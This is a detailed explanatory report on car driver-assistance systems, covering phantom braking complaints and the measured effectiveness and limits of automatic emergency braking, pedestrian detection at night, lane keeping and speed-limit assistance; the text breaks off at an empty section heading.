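Eleven drivers in France have filed a legal complaint about cars that braked suddenly, one of them on a motorway at 100 km/h. The French Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults, according to Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'*. In the United States, Subaru owners allege in a lawsuit that its EyeSight system brakes for no reason and also fails to respond in real emergencies. A braking threshold set too low would not explain the alleged failures to respond, so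 a court would have to consider more than whether the system is too sensitive.

The best-known complaints about phantom braking involved Tesla's adaptive cruise control and partial automation systems, not AEB. NHTSA investigated 695,000 Teslas over unexpected slowing while one of these systems was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the problem did not occur when the systems were off and was separate from AEB, which was always active. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on sunny highways with shadows on the road.

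After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports from drivers and Tesla, but no crashes. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action, but said it had not concluded that the cars were free of defects. A driver who turns off AEB because of such an experience would lose its protection without solving the problem.

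False braking has injured people, but it probably causes far fewer crashes than AEB prevents. In the PARTS mileage data, vehicles without AEB rear-ended another vehicle about once every 4.5 million miles. At 12,000 miles per vehicle a year, a fleet as large as the one Hyundai recalled would have about 1,100 of these crashes a year without AEB. If AEB prevents half of them, it avoids about 550 crashes a year, compared with the four that reports linked to false braking. Many cases surely go unreported, but the true number would have to be more than a hundred times higher to match the number of crashes AEB prevents.

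Reassuringly, equipped vehicles in the PARTS mileage data were not struck from behind more often than others, although a particular model with faulty software could still be struck much more often than average.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

PARTS published its main results on AEB in January and November 2025. The November study broke the results down by the worst injury to anyone in the crash.

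| Rear-end striking crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | Model years 2015–17 | Model years 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The estimate for all crashes is very precise because it is based on more than 580,000 striking crashes. But the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any bias from careful drivers being more likely to buy cars with automatic braking.

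AEB reduces injury crashes more than it reduces crashes overall, probably because it also makes the remaining crashes less severe. For example, if AEB prevented 49 out of 100 injury crashes and slowed the car enough in another six that nobody suffered a moderate or worse injury, injury crashes would fall by 55%. The actual split between prevented and less severe crashes is unknown.

AEB has also become more effective. The November study's detailed results show effectiveness of 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The study's summary gives 44% and 53%, but the smaller improvement is probably correct, since the January study by PARTS gives 46% and 52%.

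The improvement is statistically significant for crashes overall but not for serious or fatal ones. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, PARTS describes the change as significant in one part of the November study but not significant in another.

Carmakers help direct the research at PARTS, but an outside researcher, Cicchino, found similar reductions in a 2017 study. Forward collision warning with AEB reduced rear-end striking crashes by 50% and those with injuries by 56%. Warning alone reduced rear-end striking crashes by 27%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the automatic braking.

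Research outside the United States also supports a large effect. *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (Fildes, Keall and colleagues, 2015) combined data from Australia and several European countries and found that cars with AEB had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars without it. This is lower than the PARTS estimates, but the cars had early systems that worked only at low speeds. Roads, cars and crash reporting also differ between countries, so the gap between 38% and 49% is not a good measure of how much AEB has improved.

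### Why the worst crashes fall by less

AEB prevents or softens a smaller share of serious and fatal crashes than of rear-end crashes in general. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence intervals do not overlap (36.2% to 46.9% for serious and fatal crashes, 48.5% to 49.7% for all rear-end crashes). The high figure for moderate or worse injuries comes mainly from minor injuries, which make up nearly 90% of that group. PARTS estimated a 57.0% reduction for crashes with suspected minor injuries alone.

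PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes often involve very high speeds, impaired drivers or other conditions that AEB was not built to handle. Suppose AEB starts full braking at 9 m/s² one second before the car would hit a stationary vehicle, perhaps because the sensors detected it late. A car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in time, but at 100 km/h it would hit the vehicle at 59 km/h, and at 145 km/h it would hit it at 108 km/h, fast enough to kill.

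Even so, late braking is far better than none. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 100 to 59 km/h removes about 65% of it. Some crashes that would have killed someone will then cause only minor injuries, and PARTS counts these as reductions in serious crashes. At higher speeds, one second of braking removes a smaller share of the energy, so fewer crashes drop into a less serious category.

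A drunk driver may press the accelerator when the car starts to brake, which cancels automatic emergency braking in many cars. Seat belt use and occupants' age also affect who survives a crash, but PARTS adjusted for both.

The estimate for serious and fatal crashes is based on 5,744 striking crashes, about 1% of the total. Most of these were probably not fatal, so the 41.8% figure does not measure the share of rear-end deaths that AEB prevents.

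### Where AEB works less well

AEB is less effective on wet roads and in bad weather, according to the January study by PARTS. Part of the reason is probably that cars take longer to stop on wet roads. If a car travelling at 100 km/h starts braking 1.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, it can just stop in time on a dry road. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², it will hit the vehicle at about 68 km/h. Engineers could make AEB brake earlier in the rain, but it would then produce more false activations. Rain and fog also make it harder for a camera to detect the vehicle ahead.

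AEB also prevents a smaller share of crashes in the dark, on curves and at intersections. Cameras receive less light at night. On a curve, the software can more easily misjudge which vehicle is in the car's path. At an intersection, another vehicle may turn into the lane, leaving little time to brake. PARTS examined these conditions one at a time, so some of the differences may overlap. For example, wet roads and bad weather usually occur together.

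PARTS found AEB less effective on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, and least effective where the limit was below 25 mph. This is surprising because the calculations above suggest that AEB should be least effective on fast roads. However, a speed limit is a poor guide to how fast two vehicles were closing. On highways, many drivers have already started braking when they hit slow traffic, while city streets have more intersections and more vehicles pulling out. The data do not show whether these differences explain the result, nor do they show that AEB works better at higher closing speeds.

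AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup. A motorcycle is narrow, and the back of a truck can look very different from the back of a car, so the software may recognize them later. PARTS had data on few of these crashes and cautions that the small number may have influenced the results. If the weakness is real, it is worrying, because motorcyclists have little protection and a car can slide under the back of a truck.

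Heavier vehicles benefit less from AEB. PARTS found that its effectiveness rose by about 4% for every 1,000-pound reduction in a vehicle's gross weight rating, the maximum loaded weight set by the manufacturer. Weight alone should make little difference to stopping distance, because a heavier vehicle also presses its tires harder against the road. But pickups often have tires, brakes and suspension better suited to heavy loads than to short stops, and their drivers differ from those of other vehicles. PARTS could not separate the effect of weight from these other differences.

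PARTS found no statistically significant reduction in rear-end crashes for heavy-duty pickups with AEB. The system may still reduce crashes on these trucks, but the 49% average may not apply to them. This uncertainty now affects many more owners, because carmakers have extended AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) lists the Ford F-250 and Chevrolet Silverado 2500HD among the heavier models included.

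AEB was also less effective for drivers aged 65 and over, for men, and for fleet vehicles such as rental and company cars. PARTS suggests that the difference between men and women may be due to how they drive or which vehicles they use. If men are more likely to drive full-size pickups, for example, the weaker results for pickups will lower the average for men.

Systems also differ in quality, and track tests can detect some of the difference. In one NHTSA test, a car traveling at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph and has to brake without help from the driver. At this closing speed, hard braking can begin as late as 0.6 seconds before the cars would collide, so the test is much easier than stopping for a stationary car from 45 mph. In models that failed the test, AEB was less effective than average on the road.

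## Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents a much smaller share of its target crashes than ordinary AEB. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had about 9% fewer injury crashes with people outside vehicles, while ordinary AEB cut rear-end crashes by 49%. People are harder to detect than cars and often leave the system less time to brake. Most pedestrian deaths happen at night, when many of these systems work badly.

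### Why people are harder to detect than cars

A person is a small target for a car's sensors. The adult dummy in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) is 51 centimeters wide, less than a third as wide as a typical car. People also reflect radar more weakly than metal does, and their outlines change as they walk, carry bags or push a stroller.

A pedestrian tends to enter the lane from the side and can stop or turn within a single step, whereas a vehicle ahead is usually already in the lane. The software therefore has to predict whether someone walking toward the curb will wait there or keep going.

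Braking for pedestrians without false activations is harder at higher speeds. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is on course to meet the center of a car 1.8 meters wide. If the car brakes hard, at 9 m/s², it can stop in time from 40 km/h by braking 0.6 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian, who has just stepped into its path. At 80 km/h it has to brake 1.2 seconds before, when the pedestrian is still 80 centimeters outside its path and could easily stop. A system that braked for everyone who came that close would produce many false activations.

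### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Parked cars can hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the sensors until the pedestrian steps out. If a car passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h with a gap of 1 meter, an adult who walks out from between two of them at 5 km/h first becomes visible 1.9 meters from the center of the car's path. The adult will reach the center in 1.4 seconds, while the car covers 19 meters.

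| What happens | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react | None | Hits the adult at 50 km/h |
| AEB brakes 0.3 seconds after the adult appears | 15 m | Stops 4 m short |
| AEB waits until the adult is in the car's path | 9 m | Hits the adult at 20 km/h |
| A child runs out at 10 km/h, and AEB brakes after 0.3 seconds | 5 m | Hits the child at 35 km/h |
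| The same child, but the car is traveling at 30 km/h | 3 m | Hits the child at 12 km/h |

AEB can save the adult even though the driver has no time to react, but only if it starts braking before the adult is in front of the car. It cannot stop the car in time to avoid hitting the running child at either speed, although the slower car does far less harm.

Human drivers also struggle when a pedestrian suddenly appears away from a crosswalk. Marradi (2026), in *Analysis of driver reaction to a pedestrian who crosses the road*, studied this with a driving simulator and eye tracking. Drivers tended to see the pedestrian late, and their attempts to avoid a collision were often delayed or ineffective. They reacted faster and more consistently with a 30 km/h limit than with a 50 km/h limit, even though the pedestrian appeared closer to the car.

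### How many crashes pedestrian AEB prevents

The November 2025 PARTS study gives the best available US estimates, which cover pedestrians, cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs.

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction with pedestrian AEB | 95% confidence interval | Crashes of equipped vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% | 4,173 |
| Moderate or worse | 7.9% | 2.1% to 13.3% | 3,077 |
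| Serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% | 1,268 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the benefit. But the true reduction in serious and fatal crashes could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly one in five. The intervals also overlap too much for the 10.0% figure to be evidence that the system works better in the worst crashes.

PARTS left out crashes without injuries because many go unreported, and more than 90% of recorded pedestrian collisions involved an injury. If AEB slows the car enough that the pedestrian is unhurt, the crash therefore counts as prevented.

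The estimated effect depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the January study by PARTS, equipped vehicles had 4,168 target crashes and 290,485 control crashes, while unequipped vehicles had 12,883 and 660,072. The simple quasi-induced exposure formula gives a 26% reduction. Adjusting for model year, state, vehicle type and other factors lowers this to 9%. The adjustment is necessary, but a modest error in it could substantially change such a small estimate.

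Newer systems may be more effective, as the estimates were higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for 2015 to 2019, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). PARTS also found no sign that effectiveness depended on lighting, speed limit or automatic high beams, though it may have had too few crashes to detect such differences.

### Why an earlier study found a larger effect

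Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, studied nearly 1,500 crashes of 2017–2020 cars, comparing vehicles of the same model with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. With the system, the risk of a pedestrian crash was 25% to 27% lower, and the risk of one causing injury was 29% to 30% lower. The ranges reflect her two methods, crashes per insured vehicle year and quasi-induced exposure.

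For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the conditions. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) gives the results.

| Condition | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
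| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

Each group included so few crashes that these figures are rough, and finding no reduction does not prove that the system never helps. The pattern is still plausible, because on fast roads AEB has to brake before the pedestrian is in the car's path, and unlit roads are often fast. When a car turns, a pedestrian on the side street may be outside the camera's view until late, and the software has to predict a curved path.

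The gap between 27% and 8.5% is harder to explain. Excluding crashes without injuries cannot be the reason, because Cicchino found a larger benefit for injury crashes. Cyclists may account for some of the gap, since PARTS includes them and many early systems were not designed to detect them. But even if pedestrian AEB prevented 27% of crashes with pedestrians and none with anyone else, the average would fall to 8.5% only if pedestrians made up less than a third of the people hit, which is unlikely.

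Careful drivers may also have been more likely to choose the system, which was optional on the models Cicchino studied. PARTS covered many more models, including some whose systems may have been worse, and it subtracted the general improvement in newer cars. Its estimate is also less vulnerable to chance because it is based on more than ten times as many crashes. The average effect for pedestrians alone is probably above 8.5%, because that figure includes cyclists, but may well be below 27%.

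### Headlights and performance in the dark

About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to figures cited by AAA. In the dark, cameras depend on headlights and street lighting to distinguish a person from the background.

IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness and scored them on its daytime scale. Cars with the top daytime rating, "superior", generally fell to "advanced", the next level down, with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The exception was a radar-only Volkswagen, which did as well in the dark as by day but had the worst daytime result of the eight. Good headlights did not guarantee good results, since the two worst performers on low beams had headlights rated good, while a Toyota with poor headlights did best.

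When IIHS introduced an official night test later that year, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

Newer cars have done better in tests. In 2019, AAA drove four models at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing an unlit road, and all four hit it at full speed in every run. In 2025, it repeated the test with newer versions of the same models, using low beams, and they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. AAA also tested the newer cars by day and with the dummy in high-visibility clothing.

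| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

*Runs in which the car avoided the dummy.*

Darkness left the Accord less time to stop. By day it always started braking more than 11 meters from the dummy. At night it did not brake at all in two runs, and in another it started braking only 5.9 meters away and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. It avoided the dummy in two other night runs, when it started braking 8.9 and 9.9 meters away.

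The Tesla's good results at night may depend partly on the driver. The car warned AAA's driver about 25 meters from the dummy, the driver released the accelerator, and the car had slowed to roughly 30 km/h before emergency braking began about 3 meters away. A distracted driver who kept pressing the pedal would not have slowed the car this way. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla gave a warning in every run but never applied emergency braking, and it hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h.

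The 60% success rate comes from only four cars, with five runs per condition, so it does not represent new cars in general. The tests also took place at 40 km/h, so they do not show whether the systems have improved on the fast, dark roads where Cicchino found no benefit.

### Reflective clothing can confuse the sensors

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested three 2023 cars at 40 km/h, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Across all conditions, the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 88% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

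High beams helped the two weaker cars. When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, the CR-V did not slow down with low beams but cut its speed by 40% with high beams, while the CX-5's speed reduction rose from 30% to 68%. Street lighting helped less consistently. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither car slowed down.

The movement of these strips helps human drivers recognize a walking person, but Kidd told AutoInformed, in *high visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems*, that the strips probably confounded the cars' sensors. One plausible explanation is that the camera detects bright, separate lines but not the outline of the body, which would be a problem for software trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes.

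A good test rating did not rule out this weakness. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's night test (Carrier Management, 2025), but the dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue pants.

The problem persists in current cars. The German motoring club ADAC tested six of them in the dark and reported failures with reflective work clothes and children's clothing in *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six stopped in time for an adult in an ordinary safety vest, so reflective material does not always cause failures. Auto Świat's *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować* describes another test, in which most of the cars did not brake in time for a child in a reflective jacket who ran out from behind a parked car. A car has little time to brake in that situation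 whatever the child is wearing, so the jacket may not be the only cause.

Pedestrians should still wear reflective clothing at night, because they depend mainly on human drivers to see them. The risk is greatest for road workers and emergency crews, who wear such clothing every day and work close to traffic.

### Cyclists and motorcyclists

A cyclist crossing the road moves faster than a pedestrian, so a car's sensors need a wider view. If a car traveling at 50 km/h is 1.5 seconds from a collision, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 2 meters to the side of the collision point, about 6 degrees from straight ahead. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h is 6 meters to the side, at about 17 degrees, where a parked car or a building is more likely to hide them.

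There is little evidence on how many cyclist crashes AEB prevents on real roads. PARTS does not report cyclists separately and does not know which of the systems it studied could detect them. *Cyclist at 12 o’clock!*, a systematic review of in-car systems for preventing collisions with cyclists, includes a German study that found a potential benefit from automatic braking and steering. That study combined simulations of recorded crashes with test results, so it did not measure the benefit on real roads.

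PARTS counts motorcycles as vehicles, so its results for pedestrian AEB exclude motorcyclists. Its estimates for ordinary AEB are lower when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, and they do not cover crashes in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle.

### What a 10% reduction means for road deaths

An estimated 7,318 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, about 18% of all road deaths. If pedestrian AEB prevented 10% of these deaths, fitting it to every vehicle would save about 730 lives a year, or 1.8% of all road deaths, compared with fitting it to none. The confidence interval for serious and fatal crashes gives a range of about 110 to 1,300 lives. This range is optimistic because PARTS studied only frontal crashes involving a single passenger vehicle, and some pedestrians die in other kinds of crashes.

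Pedestrian AEB could save many more lives if it worked better at night. Suppose a system prevents 30% of pedestrian deaths by day and none at night. Since 77% of the deaths happen at night, it would prevent only 7% overall. If it worked equally well at night, it would prevent 30%, more than four times as many. Street lighting and better headlights would also help prevent deaths, including those involving the many older cars that have no pedestrian AEB.

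US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The Governors Highway Safety Association, which collected the figures, noted that pedestrian AEB can improve safety but did not say what caused the decline. AEB can explain very little of the decline. If the share of driving done by equipped cars rose by 6 percentage points in a year, a system that prevents 10% of pedestrian deaths involving those cars would reduce total pedestrian deaths by only about 0.6%.

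## Lane keeping and speed-limit assistance

Unintended lane departures make up about 7% of the crashes caused by cars in German insurers' database but about 43% of the deaths, according to *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) by UDV, the insurers' accident researchers. A system that kept drifting cars in their lanes could therefore save many lives. In American crash data, however, cars with lane keeping assistance have only about 5% fewer road-departure crashes than similar cars without it.

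### From the lane markings to the steering

A camera behind the windshield films the road, and software searches each image for the contrast between the markings and the pavement. It fits a curve to each line it finds. From these curves it calculates how far the car is from the line, which way the car is pointing and how sharply the road bends. It can then predict when a wheel will reach the line:

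Time to line crossing = distance to the line ÷ sideways speed

A car traveling at 100 km/h at an angle of 1 degree to its lane drifts sideways at about 0.5 meters per second, so a wheel half a meter from the line will cross it in about one second. Most lane-keeping systems do nothing if the driver has signaled, since the driver probably means to change lanes.

After a lane departure warning, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react drifts another 75 centimeters, which on a narrow road can be enough to hit a tree or an oncoming car. Lane keeping assistance steers without waiting for the driver, and if it does so with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², it stops the same drift in half a second and within 13 centimeters.

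Most cars make this correction with the power steering motor, which applies torque (twisting force) to the steering. Others brake the wheels on one side, which turns the car toward that side. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* analyzed 655 tests of 28 vehicles by the safety rating programs ANCAP, in Australia, and Euro NCAP, in Europe. Cars that steered by braking jolted occupants more, because they slowed down as well as turned.

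Drivers need to be able to overrule the system, for example to steer around a cyclist. ANCAP's rating tests allow the system to resist the driver with up to 3.5 newton-meters of torque. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that is about the force needed to hold up a 2-kilogram weight. Some of the cars that drivers had complained about exceeded that limit.

The car also has to straighten up after a correction. Some cars in the tests returned gradually to the middle of the lane. Others kept their wheels turned and headed for the opposite line, often moving sideways too fast for the system to stop them a second time. A car 1.8 meters wide has 1.7 meters to spare in a 3.5-meter lane, so if it drifts away from one line at 0.5 meters per second, it reaches the other in 3.4 seconds. That is easily enough time for a driver to straighten the wheel, unless the driver is asleep.

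Euro NCAP's test protocol *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* distinguishes ordinary lane keeping assistance, which responds to a line at the edge of the lane, from emergency lane keeping, which also responds to the edge of the road and to oncoming or overtaking traffic in the next lane. The European Union requires emergency lane keeping on new cars, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group (ETSC, 2026). Deylen and colleagues found that cars steered more sharply away from a road edge than from a painted line.

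Lane systems can also steer when there is no danger. One car in the tests repeatedly corrected its course in response to a construction seam in the tarmac. A minister told Parliament that the transport department has no figures on crashes involving a lane keeping intervention (Parallel Parliament, *Driver Information Systems*, 2025), so nobody knows how often such mistakes cause crashes in Britain.

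Lane centering steers continuously, not only when the system predicts that the car will cross a line, so a missing line or a sharp bend affects it at once.

### How the steering fails on real roads

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, studied recordings from more than 60 car models. They collected over 200 hours of driving in Florida and more than 80 hours from volunteers around the world. They measured how well the cars held the middle of the lane, so despite the paper's title, their results mainly concern lane centering. Lane keeping assistance probably shares many of lane centering's weaknesses, since it relies on similar cameras and steering motors.

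On fairly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 20 centimeters of the center of their lane. The researchers counted it as a failure if a car drifted more than 25 centimeters or the system switched itself off. They traced these failures to problems in perceiving the lane, planning a path and controlling the steering.

Perception fails when the software cannot find the line or picks the wrong one. On a pale road with white markings, one car drifted 40 centimeters to the right and then 80 centimeters to the left, toward a large truck that was passing, and the driver had to take over. Worn paint, snow, spray from other vehicles and low sun also make lines harder to detect.

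Planning can fail even when the camera detects the lines clearly. Where another lane merged from the right, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 40 centimeters to the left, and its system later disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centered where the road divided. The researchers suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line continues unchanged. But they compared single recordings at different places, so this is not good evidence that the Ford is better overall.

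Control fails when the system identifies the correct path but steers too weakly or too late. In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 meters to the right. In a 3.5-meter lane, that would put a car of ordinary width about 35 centimeters over the line.

The likely cause is a safety limit on the torque or on how quickly the steering can turn. In a bend of radius R, a car traveling at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. The steering torque has to build up as the bend tightens. At a constant speed, and if the banking of the road does not change, Wang and colleagues show that:

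Required rate of torque increase ∝ v³ × change in curvature per meter

A car that enters a bend at 90 km/h instead of 60 km/h needs its steering torque to rise about 3.4 times as fast, because the required rate increases with the cube of speed (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). If the lane-keeping system cannot raise the torque that quickly, the car drifts toward the outside of the bend.

Outward drift increased in proportion to curvature, but the effect was small on average. Based on the fitted line, drift was only about 8 centimeters greater in a bend with a radius of 100 meters than on a straight road. The 1.2-meter drift was therefore an extreme case. Skilled human drivers tended to move slightly toward the inside of a bend, which left them more room for error.

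The failures most often involved faded markings, poor contrast and sharp curves. A statistical model trained on the recordings predicted a markedly higher risk of drifting in bends with a radius below about 170 meters, and less reliable steering above about 61 mph. The study helps explain why the systems fail, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they fail, because the researchers selected failures and then added a similar amount of normal driving for comparison.

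### How many road departures lane systems prevent

The November 2025 study by PARTS compared vehicles that had different combinations of lane systems with vehicles that had none.

| Systems on the vehicle | All road departures | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5% to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7% to 9.4%) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 9.2% (5.1% to 13.2%) | Not significant |
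| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4.4% (1.3% to 7.4%) | 10.6% (4.9% to 15.9%) | 12% (0.9% to 21.2%) |

*Reduction in crashes, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means an increase.*

Lane departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect at any level of injury, but adding lane keeping assistance produced a small but significant benefit. This makes sense, since a warning is of little use to a driver who is asleep or reacts too late.

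PARTS found a 4.4% reduction in all crashes with the full set of systems, slightly smaller than the 5.3% without lane centering, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. There is therefore no good reason in these data to think that centering prevents road departures that lane keeping assistance would not, although PARTS describes the full set as having the greatest and most consistent benefit.

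The reductions look larger for crashes with injuries, but PARTS found no statistically significant difference between injury levels. It also found no significant improvement between the 2015–2019 and 2020–2023 model years, while automatic emergency braking (AEB) clearly improved.

These small percentages result from a large statistical adjustment. In the January study by PARTS, vehicles with warning and lane keeping had 31,408 road departures and 202,283 control crashes, while vehicles with no lane system had 133,761 and 586,899. The simple quasi-induced exposure formula gives a 32% reduction. Adjusting for model year, vehicle type, speed limit and other factors lowers it to 5%. For vehicles that also had centering, the adjustment lowers the figure from 40% to 4%.

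As with pedestrian AEB, the result depends heavily on this adjustment, which is so large that a fairly small error in it could double the estimated benefit or eliminate it.

Lane departure warning alone appeared to work better where the speed limit was 65 mph or more, while the full set of lane systems appeared to work worse there, a pattern PARTS calls unintuitive. Lane systems were less effective in fleet vehicles.

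UDV is more positive about lane systems than its data justify. It examined crashes that followed an unintended lane departure, 59 in cars without a lane system and 16 in cars with one. The shares of run-off-road crashes and of collisions with oncoming vehicles were each about 3 percentage points lower in the equipped group. But one crash is 6 percentage points of that group, so each difference amounts to about half a crash. UDV did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

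### Why forecasts are higher than the crash data

Forecasts for lane systems are much higher than the PARTS results. *Emergency lane keeping*, a product page from Bosch, which supplies the technology, puts the benefit at up to 26% of relevant crashes with injuries or deaths, based on a German crash database of 2011. Deylen and colleagues cite a forecast by Monash University in Australia that lane keeping assistance and emergency lane keeping could prevent 22% of fatal crashes caused by unintended lane departures.

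Both forecasts estimate how many past crashes the technology could have prevented, while PARTS counts crashes of cars that already have it. The studies also cover different crashes. The Australian researchers included head-on crashes and sideswipes but left out crashes on roads with limits of 70 km/h or less, unsealed roads, and roads covered in snow or ice. PARTS counts single-vehicle road departures at all speeds and on all surfaces, including those in which a driver skidded or swerved to avoid something.

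An invented example shows how a high forecast and a low measurement can both be right. Suppose lane keeping assistance prevents 25% of road departures when it is on and conditions suit it. If only half of drivers leave it on, it prevents only 12.5%. If, in addition, only 60% of road departures happen in suitable conditions, the figure falls to 7.5%, close to what PARTS measured.

Older studies of real crashes also found larger effects. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cicchino in which lane departure warning reduced relevant crashes by 11% to 21%. Part of that reduction may be because careful drivers were more likely to buy the system. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2022), a review of earlier research, rated the benefit of lane departure warning as unclear. It rated lane keeping assistance as beneficial, but less so than AEB combined with forward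 collision warning.

### What keeps the benefit small

Lane systems that only look for painted lines give no protection on the many rural roads where the lines are faded or missing. Emergency lane keeping can respond to the edge of the pavement instead. PARTS had no information on the markings at the crash sites, so it could not measure how much poor markings reduce the systems' benefit.

Many drivers who run off the road are too impaired for a brief steering correction to help. About a quarter of road deaths in the EU are related to alcohol, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). A drunk or sleeping driver may drift out again seconds after the system has steered the car back. In the German crashes, some drivers of cars with lane systems were tired, distracted or suddenly ill. UDV recommends linking lane systems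 to driver monitoring, so that the car can stop itself if the driver does not respond.

Speeding can also take a car beyond the limits of its lane-keeping system. A bend with a radius of 200 meters requires a sideways acceleration of 1.9 m/s² at 70 km/h but 3.9 m/s² at 100 km/h. A system with limited steering torque may keep the car in its lane at the lower speed but not at the higher one, and more steering will not help if the tires lose their grip on a wet road.

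Many lane-keeping systems do not work at low speeds. UDV gives typical minimum speeds of 60 or 72 km/h, which rules out most city streets. Cars that drift out of their lane also kill people in cities, especially when they hit trees, and UDV recommends lowering the threshold at least to 30 km/h. This would cause more false activations, because city streets have confusing markings and drivers often need to steer around parked cars and cyclists.

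Drivers switch lane systems off more often than the other systems PARTS studied, but this alone cannot explain why lane departure warning and lane keeping perform so much worse than AEB. Even if only half of drivers kept them on, and those drivers had the same underlying crash risk as the rest, a measured reduction of 5.3% would mean a reduction of about 11% when the systems were on.

### How a car knows the speed limit

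Speed-limit assistance, which EU law calls intelligent speed assistance, addresses speeding, one of the dangers that lane systems handle badly. The EU requires it on new cars. A camera reads speed limit signs, and satellite positioning locates the car on a digital map of speed limits. ETSC's *Commission outlines plans for safer cars, vans and lorries* describes it as a system that drivers can override.

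The camera and the map fail in different ways. A camera can detect a temporary limit at roadworks that is not on the map, but it may read a sign meant only for an exit lane or miss one hidden behind a truck. The map supplies the limit where no sign is in view, but it may be out of date, or the software may place the car on a parallel road. When the camera and the map disagree, the software has to select one of the two limits.

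Carmakers raised this problem before the systems became compulsory. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, wanted to introduce the systems gradually and develop reliable ways of sending speed limits to cars, such as short-range radio, according to Autovista24's *European road safety plans require more active systems in new models*. EU law now provides for digital speed limit data on motorways, primary roads and major urban areas, which should reduce errors there, but many minor roads are not included.

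Even a fairly accurate system can annoy careful drivers. Suppose a system shows the correct limit for 95% of the distance driven, one that is too low for 2.5%, and one that is too high for 2.5%. A driver who speeds for 10% of the distance and otherwise drives right at the limit gets a false warning for about 2.3% of the distance and a correct one for about 9.8%, so nearly one warning in five is false. The false share rises to more than seven in ten for a driver who speeds for only 1% of the distance, and to all warnings for a driver who never speeds.

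When the displayed limit is too high, the driver gets no warning. Someone who relies on the display instead of watching for signs could then speed without knowing it.

### Warning the driver or slowing the car

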